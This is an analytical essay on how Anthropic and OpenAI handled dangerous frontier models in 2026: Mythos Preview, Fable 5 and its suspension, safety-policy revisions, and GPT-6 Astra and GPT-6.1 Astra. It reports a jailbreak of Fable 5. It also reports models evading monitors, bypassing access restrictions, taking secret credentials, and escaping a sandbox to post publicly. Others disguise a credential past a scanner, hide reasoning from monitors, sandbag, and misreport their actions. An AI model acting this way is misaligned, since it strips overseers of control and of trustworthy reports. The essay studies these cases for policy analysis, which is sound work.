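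Anthropic gave two main reasons for withholding the model. The company had no safeguards that could reliably stop criminals from misusing it, and it expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to have similar models soon. Defenders therefore needed a head start. According to Anthropic's technical account, over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched at the announcement. A public release would have let attackers look for the same flaws before anyone had patched them.

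Partners in the project, called Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and several security companies. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. It also discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

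Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing anything as capable as Mythos Preview to the public. The delay was therefore of some use, because the company could learn from failures that would do little damage before deciding on a wider release.

### What the defenders repaired

The best-known result came from Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 security flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. An earlier search with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

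Mythos Preview found about 12 times as many Firefox bugs as Opus 4.6, but that ratio doesn't measure how much better the model was. The searches covered different versions of the browser, and Mozilla's team may have put more work into the later one. Mozilla wrote that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. But a team could now find so many bugs more quickly.

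By May 22 the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. At one bank the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Outsiders can't check most of these figures, because publishing the details before users have installed the fixes would help attackers.

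Anthropic published more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage reached by May 22 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About 91% of the flaws that experts checked were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the unchecked flaws are similar, the search found nearly 3,900 serious ones. The 530 reports include 175 that Anthropic sent without a full check because some maintainers had asked for them directly.

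Only 14% of the reported flaws had patches. Anthropic expected more patches, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it thought its count had missed some. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies that repaired their own code were much faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an ordinary Anthropic model. Restricted access to Mythos Preview therefore helped large firms with security teams more quickly than it helped the volunteers whose code those firms often use.

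On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 partner organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, far more than the 200 or so partners.

A larger group is also harder to protect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each partner had an independent 1% chance of letting a criminal steal its access. The chance of at least one theft would be about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Because of this risk, Anthropic requires new partners to meet its security standards. It can also cut off a stolen account once someone notices the theft.

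Checking partners also does little about competing goals. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, took nearly all the unsanctioned actions in the British tests of July 2026, although its operators were government testers with no criminal intent.

### A safety policy without a threshold for hacking

Anthropic's main rule for decisions about dangerous models did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, took effect on February 24. Version 3.1, a minor revision, replaced it five days before the April announcement. The policy has four capability thresholds:

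1. Help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
2. Help for expert teams in making new kinds that could do far more damage than Covid-19.
3. Opportunities for an AI system to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
4. Automation of research, including AI research, to the point where two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would take one year.

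None of the four covers hacking. Earlier versions listed cyber operations as an ability under assessment, but version 3.0 dropped the reference without explanation. OpenAI's framework does have thresholds for cyber ability. Anthropic's decision shows that a company can be more cautious than its rules require, but those rules would also have allowed a general release.

The policy's main new requirement is a risk report every three to six months. It covers all public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. For each danger, Anthropic must describe the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Company experts write the report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer then decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

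Anthropic must also state when it thinks a model poses a high absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is low because competitors sell something similar. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, must also approve the report. This makes it harder for an executive to use a competitor's recklessness as an excuse. But an outside review is required only if the model crosses a very high threshold of research ability and the public version of the report omits important information.

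Anthropic's risk ratings depend heavily on judgment. In February it decided that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) admitted in the policy's public log that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with the much higher one in the list above. Anthropic had by then committed to publishing a report on sabotage risk for every more capable model, which only partly made up for raising the threshold as its models were getting close to it.

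The policy has continued to change. In April, version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons two weeks before the next major release. Each revision may have good technical reasons, but a developer is less constrained by a limit it can rewrite shortly before a launch than by one that someone else controls.

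### Pausing only with a lead

Until February, Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 makes the commitment depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
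| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

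"Highly capable" refers to the fourth threshold, so the promise to delay does not apply to a model that is merely very good at hacking. The policy also does not define a significant lead in months. Version 3.1 clarifies that Anthropic can still pause in other situations, but it does not have to.

Anthropic argues in its defence that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If it stopped while others continued, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time*, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

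This fits the earlier example of a developer with a rival, where delay is much harder to justify if the rival may release first. But most of that effect came from the developer's own loss of business. For society as a whole, the rival makes waiting counterproductive only if the rival is considerably less careful than the developer, and Anthropic itself judges whether that is true.

The rule is also little help in a close race. If two developers adopted it and were level, neither would have a significant lead, so each would have to delay only if it had strong evidence that the other had contained the risk. The evaluators that Anthropic later agreed to admit could supply such evidence, but only if its competitors admit them too.

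Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they at first disliked the change, mainly because losing the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to view it more favourably after reading the policy closely. A footnote in the old policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about this than to retain a promise it would probably break.

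Williams and Freund still had several objections. If a company reports a high risk but argues for going ahead, the public and lawmakers will be less alarmed than if it paused. Other companies had copied Anthropic's framework and might now weaken their own. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. Williams and Freund suggested some easy improvements, such as requiring the board's approval for every model above a certain level of ability.

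Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first of his two essays on the change, he treats it mainly as a question of trust and says Anthropic is abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. The escape clause weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a promise. But Williams and Freund agree that the company let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and this makes it reasonable to doubt its new promises.

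### Fable 5 and its 18-day suspension

On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. On June 2 it repeated that it had not yet developed them. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The company did this by blocking far more than it needed to. Small AI systems called classifiers check what users ask Fable 5 and what it answers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that if a request seems to involve hacking, the older model Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The classifiers also stop many harmless requests, so that a user who gets slightly past them reaches only harmless material. Anthropic had not found a way to distinguish a bank from a criminal, so it withheld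 most of the disputed ability from both.

Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department sent the export-control directive that led Anthropic to switch off both models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The directive gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its safeguards.

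The evidence came from Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. Its researchers had used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the government has not published evidence that contradicts its findings.

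There was still a case for a temporary suspension. Officials had learned of a possible hole in the safeguards of a very capable model, and they could reverse a shutdown but not a successful attack. But the directive was poorly suited to the purpose. It barred foreigners, although a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone. Mythos 5 also went offline, even though the Amazon report concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so defenders lost the new version of the tool meant for them.

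Anthropic trained another classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses more ordinary programming requests. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, about 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic reported that CAISI, the US testing centre, had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a shutdown.

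The companies involved also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Such scores would give officials a reason to treat a minor jailbreak differently from one that gives access to all of a model's dangerous abilities.

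### The June order and the argument over licensing

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the suspension, set out a less drastic procedure, a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before trusted partners receive a model. The order also created a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software flaws. Anthropic, one of the companies facing review, says it worked closely with the government while officials developed this approach.

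A bad test result does not by itself stop a launch under the order, because developers take part voluntarily. Officials can ask for better safeguards or a smaller launch, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If the developer refuses, officials need a different legal power, such as export controls.

Testing before release did not prevent the dispute over Fable 5 either. American officials, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards before the launch. The Amazon report reached the government afterwards. A review procedure therefore also needs rules for who examines new evidence, how serious it must be to justify a withdrawal, and how soon the developer gets an answer.

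The suspension strengthens the Center for American Progress's argument that Washington runs a de facto licensing system. The Commerce Department had required an actual licence, but dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised early access for government testers, technical staff to help them, computing power for government research and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. It said these commitments extended earlier work and a voluntary standard, but it made them while its best product was unavailable.

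The administration can correctly reply that the controls came from export law, not the June order, and that it lifted them within weeks. But export controls leave developers with less certainty than a formal licence would. A licensing law could specify what evidence officials need and let a court review their decision. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, warns companies that they may need to start checking their users' nationality.

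Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that withdrawing a model for every narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all releases, since no developer can prevent jailbreaks completely. A licensing law that demanded perfect safeguards would have the same effect. It could also protect large developers from smaller competitors that can't afford months of testing. A better test would be how much a model adds to what attackers can already do, though officials would then have to know what models from other countries can do.

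### Kimi K3 and the time that restriction buys

In July the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model. A directive like the one sent to Anthropic could not recall them, and the June order would not have helped because it relies on the developer's cooperation.

Open weights also help defenders. A volunteer maintainer or a small hospital can use K3 to examine their software without joining a partner programme, and can keep the code on their own machines. But attackers get the model at the same time as defenders.

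The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. If that gap is counted from April 7, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would arrive between early August and early November 2026. On that estimate, K3 came out slightly too early to match Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, but that forecast included models whose weights stay private.

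Four to seven months is a short time for the repairs needed. If maintainers produced the 75 known patches between April 7 and May 22, they fixed fewer than two serious flaws a day. To repair the estimated 3,900 serious open-source flaws, they would have to work about 11 times as fast to finish within seven months, or about 19 times as fast to finish within four. The real gap may be smaller, because Anthropic's count was probably too low and the early weeks were probably the slowest. Users also have to install each patch before it protects them.

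The 30-day government review would use up about a seventh to a quarter of the same head start if it delayed defenders but not competing developers. Officials could avoid most of this delay by letting a few defenders begin work during the review, but the order gives the government access before partners get it.

The head start is still worth having. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws within weeks, and attackers with a later open model will not find those flaws in an up-to-date copy of Firefox. The benefit depends on what defenders do during the delay, so a developer that withholds a model for as long without helping anyone repair software gains much less safety.

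### Does restriction also serve Anthropic?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) recounted that people were already debating whether Anthropic was hyping an ordinary improvement before Mozilla published its results. Restricting access has other commercial benefits. Competitors find it harder to copy a model when they can't collect its answers, and large partners that build their security work around it may become long-term customers.

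The prices give the objection some support. After using their free credits, partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, according to *Behold Mythos!*, so partners paid two and a half times as much for the restricted model. A company that cared only about profit might also sell a limited version to everyone and a better one to a few customers at a higher price.

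But the danger was more than marketing. Mozilla repaired the flaws in its browser, and in the British institute's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic also gave up two months of public sales of its best model and offered up to $100 million of free use. The free use cost the company less than that, because the figure is based on the price of the service, not the expense of running it. Still, a purely commercial plan probably would not have required giving up so much.

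Nobody outside Anthropic can separate the two motives, and both may be real. The choice of partners matters more, because it can distort competition whatever the motive. A security company with access to Mythos Preview can find flaws that an excluded competitor will miss, and JPMorgan Chase could begin repairs before a smaller bank. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. On October 6, it opened three levels of access to security professionals, who apply to Anthropic.

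## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one model released, one withheld

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the highest danger level in the company's safety policy. Less than four weeks later, it cancelled the launch of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had a written rule for this kind of model, unlike Anthropic, which had withheld Mythos Preview although its policy had no threshold for hacking.

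### High and Critical abilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy on AI abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical work, hacking, and using AI to speed up AI development. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

| | High | Critical |
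|---|---|---|
| General meaning | The model makes an existing danger significantly worse | The model creates a new kind of danger |
| Hacking | It automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
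| When safeguards must be ready | Before release and, for hacking, before large-scale internal use | During development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model |

Before a release, OpenAI must list the ways the model could cause severe harm, measure how well its safeguards block each one and judge the risk that remains. Malicious users and a misaligned model need separate safeguards. Checking customers' identities can help against malicious users, but to address misalignment OpenAI has to show, for example, that the model reliably follows instructions, that monitors would stop it in time, or that it lacks the access to do serious damage.

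The framework doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability of harm. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

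Under the stricter rule for Critical models, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't set that standard, and its examples of safeguards cover only the High level. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for their advice. A board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but no one outside the company has to approve it.

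OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. For example, if a competitor sold an equally good flaw-finding agent to anyone, OpenAI could relax some of its checks on customers, since criminals could already buy such an agent.

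The clause stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. It also makes more sense for misuse than for competing goals, because a competitor's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's model less likely to act against its operators. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it explained its decision on Astra.

### From the August warning to the release

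OpenAI had slowed down before it knew how capable Astra was. After it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion in July, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each job individually before letting the job resume.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra had performed well enough in tests over the previous few days that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

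OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, disclosed a larger pause, in which the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. Some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements and continued.

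The company also changed how it responds to alarms. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each token, and automated investigators examine anything suspicious in more detail. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and let the run continue. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

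OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

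OpenAI first released Astra to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The launched version could review and patch code but refused to write exploits that prove a flaw is real, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. A small group of testers received the advanced hacking functions, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later.

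### The benefits and the protection against misuse

In *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, OpenAI said the model could quickly do anything a person can do on a computer. The company claimed the best results yet in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, compared with 60.5 for Sol, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests.

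These scores come mostly from OpenAI's own tests and don't measure how much customers gain. The Preparedness Framework doesn't require that measurement, because its only criterion is whether the remaining risk is low enough. OpenAI therefore didn't have to weigh benefits against risks the way the earlier delay example does, where a larger benefit can justify a larger risk.

The main protection against misuse is the model's own refusal. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time. But real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI chose these prompts because they were difficult. In the public product, separate classifiers also check for misuse, and OpenAI can ban an account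 after repeated attempts.

### Better conduct and less readable reasoning

OpenAI tested whether Astra would respect limits that Sol often ignored. In most of these tests, the company switched off the public product's safeguards to see how the models themselves behaved.

| What the model did wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety monitor that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
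| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target instead of solving a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeyed improper instructions on a simulated message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Caused harm such as an unauthorised purchase in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Astra improves greatly across several kinds of test. In the office work, the rates fall to 8% for Sol and 3% for Astra when the models get OpenAI's usual instructions on when to ask the user for approval. OpenAI created the first two tests after Astra finished training, so Astra can't have learned the answers. The test with the planted target recreates the pressure that came before the Hugging Face intrusion, since many of its tasks may be impossible. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match this test, though it did penalise cheating on other tasks.

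Astra still exceeded its authority at times. In a simulation of OpenAI's own programming work, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, it took a secret login from a running service and used it to read messages. Monitors also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking tests, Astra attacked outsiders, and an explicit ban on internet use reduced these attacks from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500.

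Good results are weaker evidence if a model can tell that it is being tested. In the programming simulation, Astra's chain of thought showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra and found this awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. In one Apollo test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

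The usual way to investigate this problem is to read the model's chain of thought, but Astra's contained less incriminating information than Sol's. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less and avoided detection. When instructed to, it could also deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. Forkast reports that a measure of the model's control over its chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. OpenAI did not know why.

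This affects the most reassuring figures, the 34 severe flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in the programming simulation, because the monitors judged misconduct partly by reading the chain of thought. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the monitors caught 90% of Sol's severe misconduct and only 70% of Astra's. Sol would then have had about 81 cases, 8 of them undetected, and Astra about 49 cases, 15 of them undetected. Astra would have behaved better overall but had more undetected cases. The whole improvement would be an illusion only if the monitors were less than half as good at detecting Astra's misconduct as Sol's, which seems unlikely for actions as visible as deleting data.

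OpenAI released Astra anyway because it considered good alignment the main protection and monitoring a second layer. It extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use for customers. If the monitor stops an agent in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and let the agent continue. The company admitted that if later models kept getting harder to monitor at the same rate, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misconduct.

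Critics thought OpenAI's conclusion was too favourable. Transformer raised the possibility that Astra behaved well in order to pass the tests, and nobody knew whether it would behave as well when it was sure it wasn't being tested. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argued that some of the good behaviour could be a warning sign, and that OpenAI had not justified its claim that the model can't hide reasoning inside ordinary text. On September 9, six days after the launch began, OpenAI revised the system card to say more about the limits of its alignment tests.

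### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, inside ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. On September 28 it confirmed that it had dropped the plan. Most of what is publicly known comes from remarks by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, to the *Wall Street Journal*.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. But it was worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It was also less honest about its work. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose its actions.

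Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. Suppose the bank's flaw-finding agent loses access to a test server halfway through a job. It might give up, persist by asking an engineer for new access, or use a password it found in someone else's files. Training that rewards only finished jobs favours using the password over giving up, and may not distinguish using the password from asking for access. If the agent then leaves the password out of its report, the engineer has no reason to look for a problem.

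OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the decline and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, later versions of GPT-6 will use the same base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, so the cancellation delayed this line of models but did not end it.

### How the two decisions fit the rule

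| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct compared with the previous model | Better at respecting limits and more honest | Worse in both respects |
| Public evidence | A long system card, with findings from several outside testers | Press reports of an OpenAI manager's remarks |
| Decision | Release, with the strongest hacking functions restricted | No release |
| What happened next | OpenAI sold access and monitored tool use | OpenAI began an investigation and planned further training |

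As the framework required, OpenAI strengthened safeguards during Astra's development, held back work that didn't meet the new requirements, and concluded before the launch that the remaining risk was low enough. It is less clear whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard. It stopped only some of the training in August, and it restarted the largest run four days before officially classifying Astra as Critical.

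OpenAI could reply that in August it only suspected Astra was Critical, and that it specified the necessary safeguards before making the designation. *Path to Astra* does describe protections against both malicious users and a misaligned model, but OpenAI wrote this description while preparing Astra for release, so the standard developed alongside the model that had to meet it. As late as August 18, the company still described updating its Preparedness Framework as future work, although it had expected to do so before any model reached this level.

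The framework permitted OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but may not have required it to. The company reported that the model's conduct had worsened, not that it had crossed a new capability threshold. A model that ignores its limits weakens the argument that safeguards are sufficient, and the framework lets the advisory group recommend safer conditions for release or better safeguards. OpenAI did not publish an error limit that GPT-6.1 Astra had exceeded, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short or whether a future model with the same results would also fail.

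In explaining both decisions, OpenAI compared the new model with the one before it. Such comparisons are useful for showing whether training made the model safer or less safe, but the framework's test is whether the remaining risk is low enough. Suppose that three successive models overstep their limits in 19%, 3% and 6% of tests. By comparison with their predecessors, the second looks like a success and the third like a failure, although the third oversteps far less often than the first. All three might be too dangerous for a hospital's computers, or acceptable with narrow permissions.

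OpenAI also gave up less by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have by withholding GPT-6 Astra. It already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it lost only the improvement from one model to the next. The decision shows that the company will cancel a planned product because of how the model behaves. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if its best available model failed the same tests while a competitor was ahead.

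### The November debate about unreleased models

Two months later, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about models more powerful than any either company had released. On November 24, Mills reported that many of them no longer believed these models could be released safely. People familiar with the debates described two main worries.

One was that reinforcement learning makes models better at getting rewards by breaking rules as well as by doing the work. The other was that the most advanced models show less of their reasoning and sometimes write a misleading version that satisfies the monitors. Such behavior would go further than OpenAI's published findings on Astra, which came mostly from tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors. Mills's sources were anonymous and the article gives no test results, so nobody outside the companies can check how often this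 happens or how many employees share the concern.

Some employees thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or let outsiders use them through narrower products, for example in science or mathematics. Some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

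OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers the models it uses internally as well as those it releases. In these replies, neither company committed to a particular limit on internal use.

The next day Dario Amodei called a related accusation, that Anthropic was too willing to let AI systems make decisions that belong to people, "absurd", according to Business Standard. But he accepted that AI may need less autonomy in some areas, such as alignment research and helping to develop more capable versions of itself. AI developers do much of this work internally, so refusing to sell a model would not restrict that work.

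### What withholding a model leaves in place

OpenAI had already trained a model to work alone for very long periods and given it only to a limited group of its own staff. According to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), the model disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, but during internal use it also did things that the company's tests had not revealed.

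In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the project's instructions were for participants to publish on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and posted its results on the website. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. This did little harm, though a leaked password or a dangerous exploit would have been just as hard to take back.

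In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past it. Each step could look harmless to a monitor that checked actions one at a time. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small number of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

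Internal use made these problems easier to correct, because few people had access and OpenAI could stop the model at once. But the new safeguards did not cover everything the company ran. On the day OpenAI published this account, its staff found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The company later said its monitoring had not covered every training run and test that used tools.

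OpenAI strengthened its isolation and monitoring in August, but less than a month after the large training run restarted, an agent in training got through a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, Digital Trends reported. Agents can also harm people who never chose to use them. Engadget reported that OpenAI had found more than 50 cases in which its agents posted images supplied by ChatGPT users to photo-sharing websites.

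Withholding a model prevents criminals from buying access to it, stops competitors from training their own models on its answers, and means far fewer copies run at once. It does less to reduce the risk from a model with competing goals, because the model may have more valuable access inside the company than any customer would give it. A model that helps write monitoring software or train its successor could weaken the controls on every later model. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model able to get around OpenAI's monitoring could leave the company unable to track all its other risks.

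Suppose, for illustration, that a model would carry out a million tasks a day for customers and 10,000 for its developer, with the same rate of serious failure. Withholding it from customers would prevent 99% of the failures. But if the average failure inside the company did 100 times as much damage because the model had greater access there, internal use would account for half of the expected harm, and withholding the model would prevent only the other half. If staff also ran it without the safeguards in customers' versions, withholding it would prevent an even smaller share of the harm.

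Offering only narrower products has a similar limit, because OpenAI would still have to run the full model somewhere and contain it. The company could let an unreleased model work on a mathematical problem and publish only the proof, which mathematicians can check. A software patch is riskier, since it could contain a hidden flaw that reviewers miss. Ending the training of new models would avoid creating more dangerous ones, but it would leave the existing models in use and wouldn't bind competitors.

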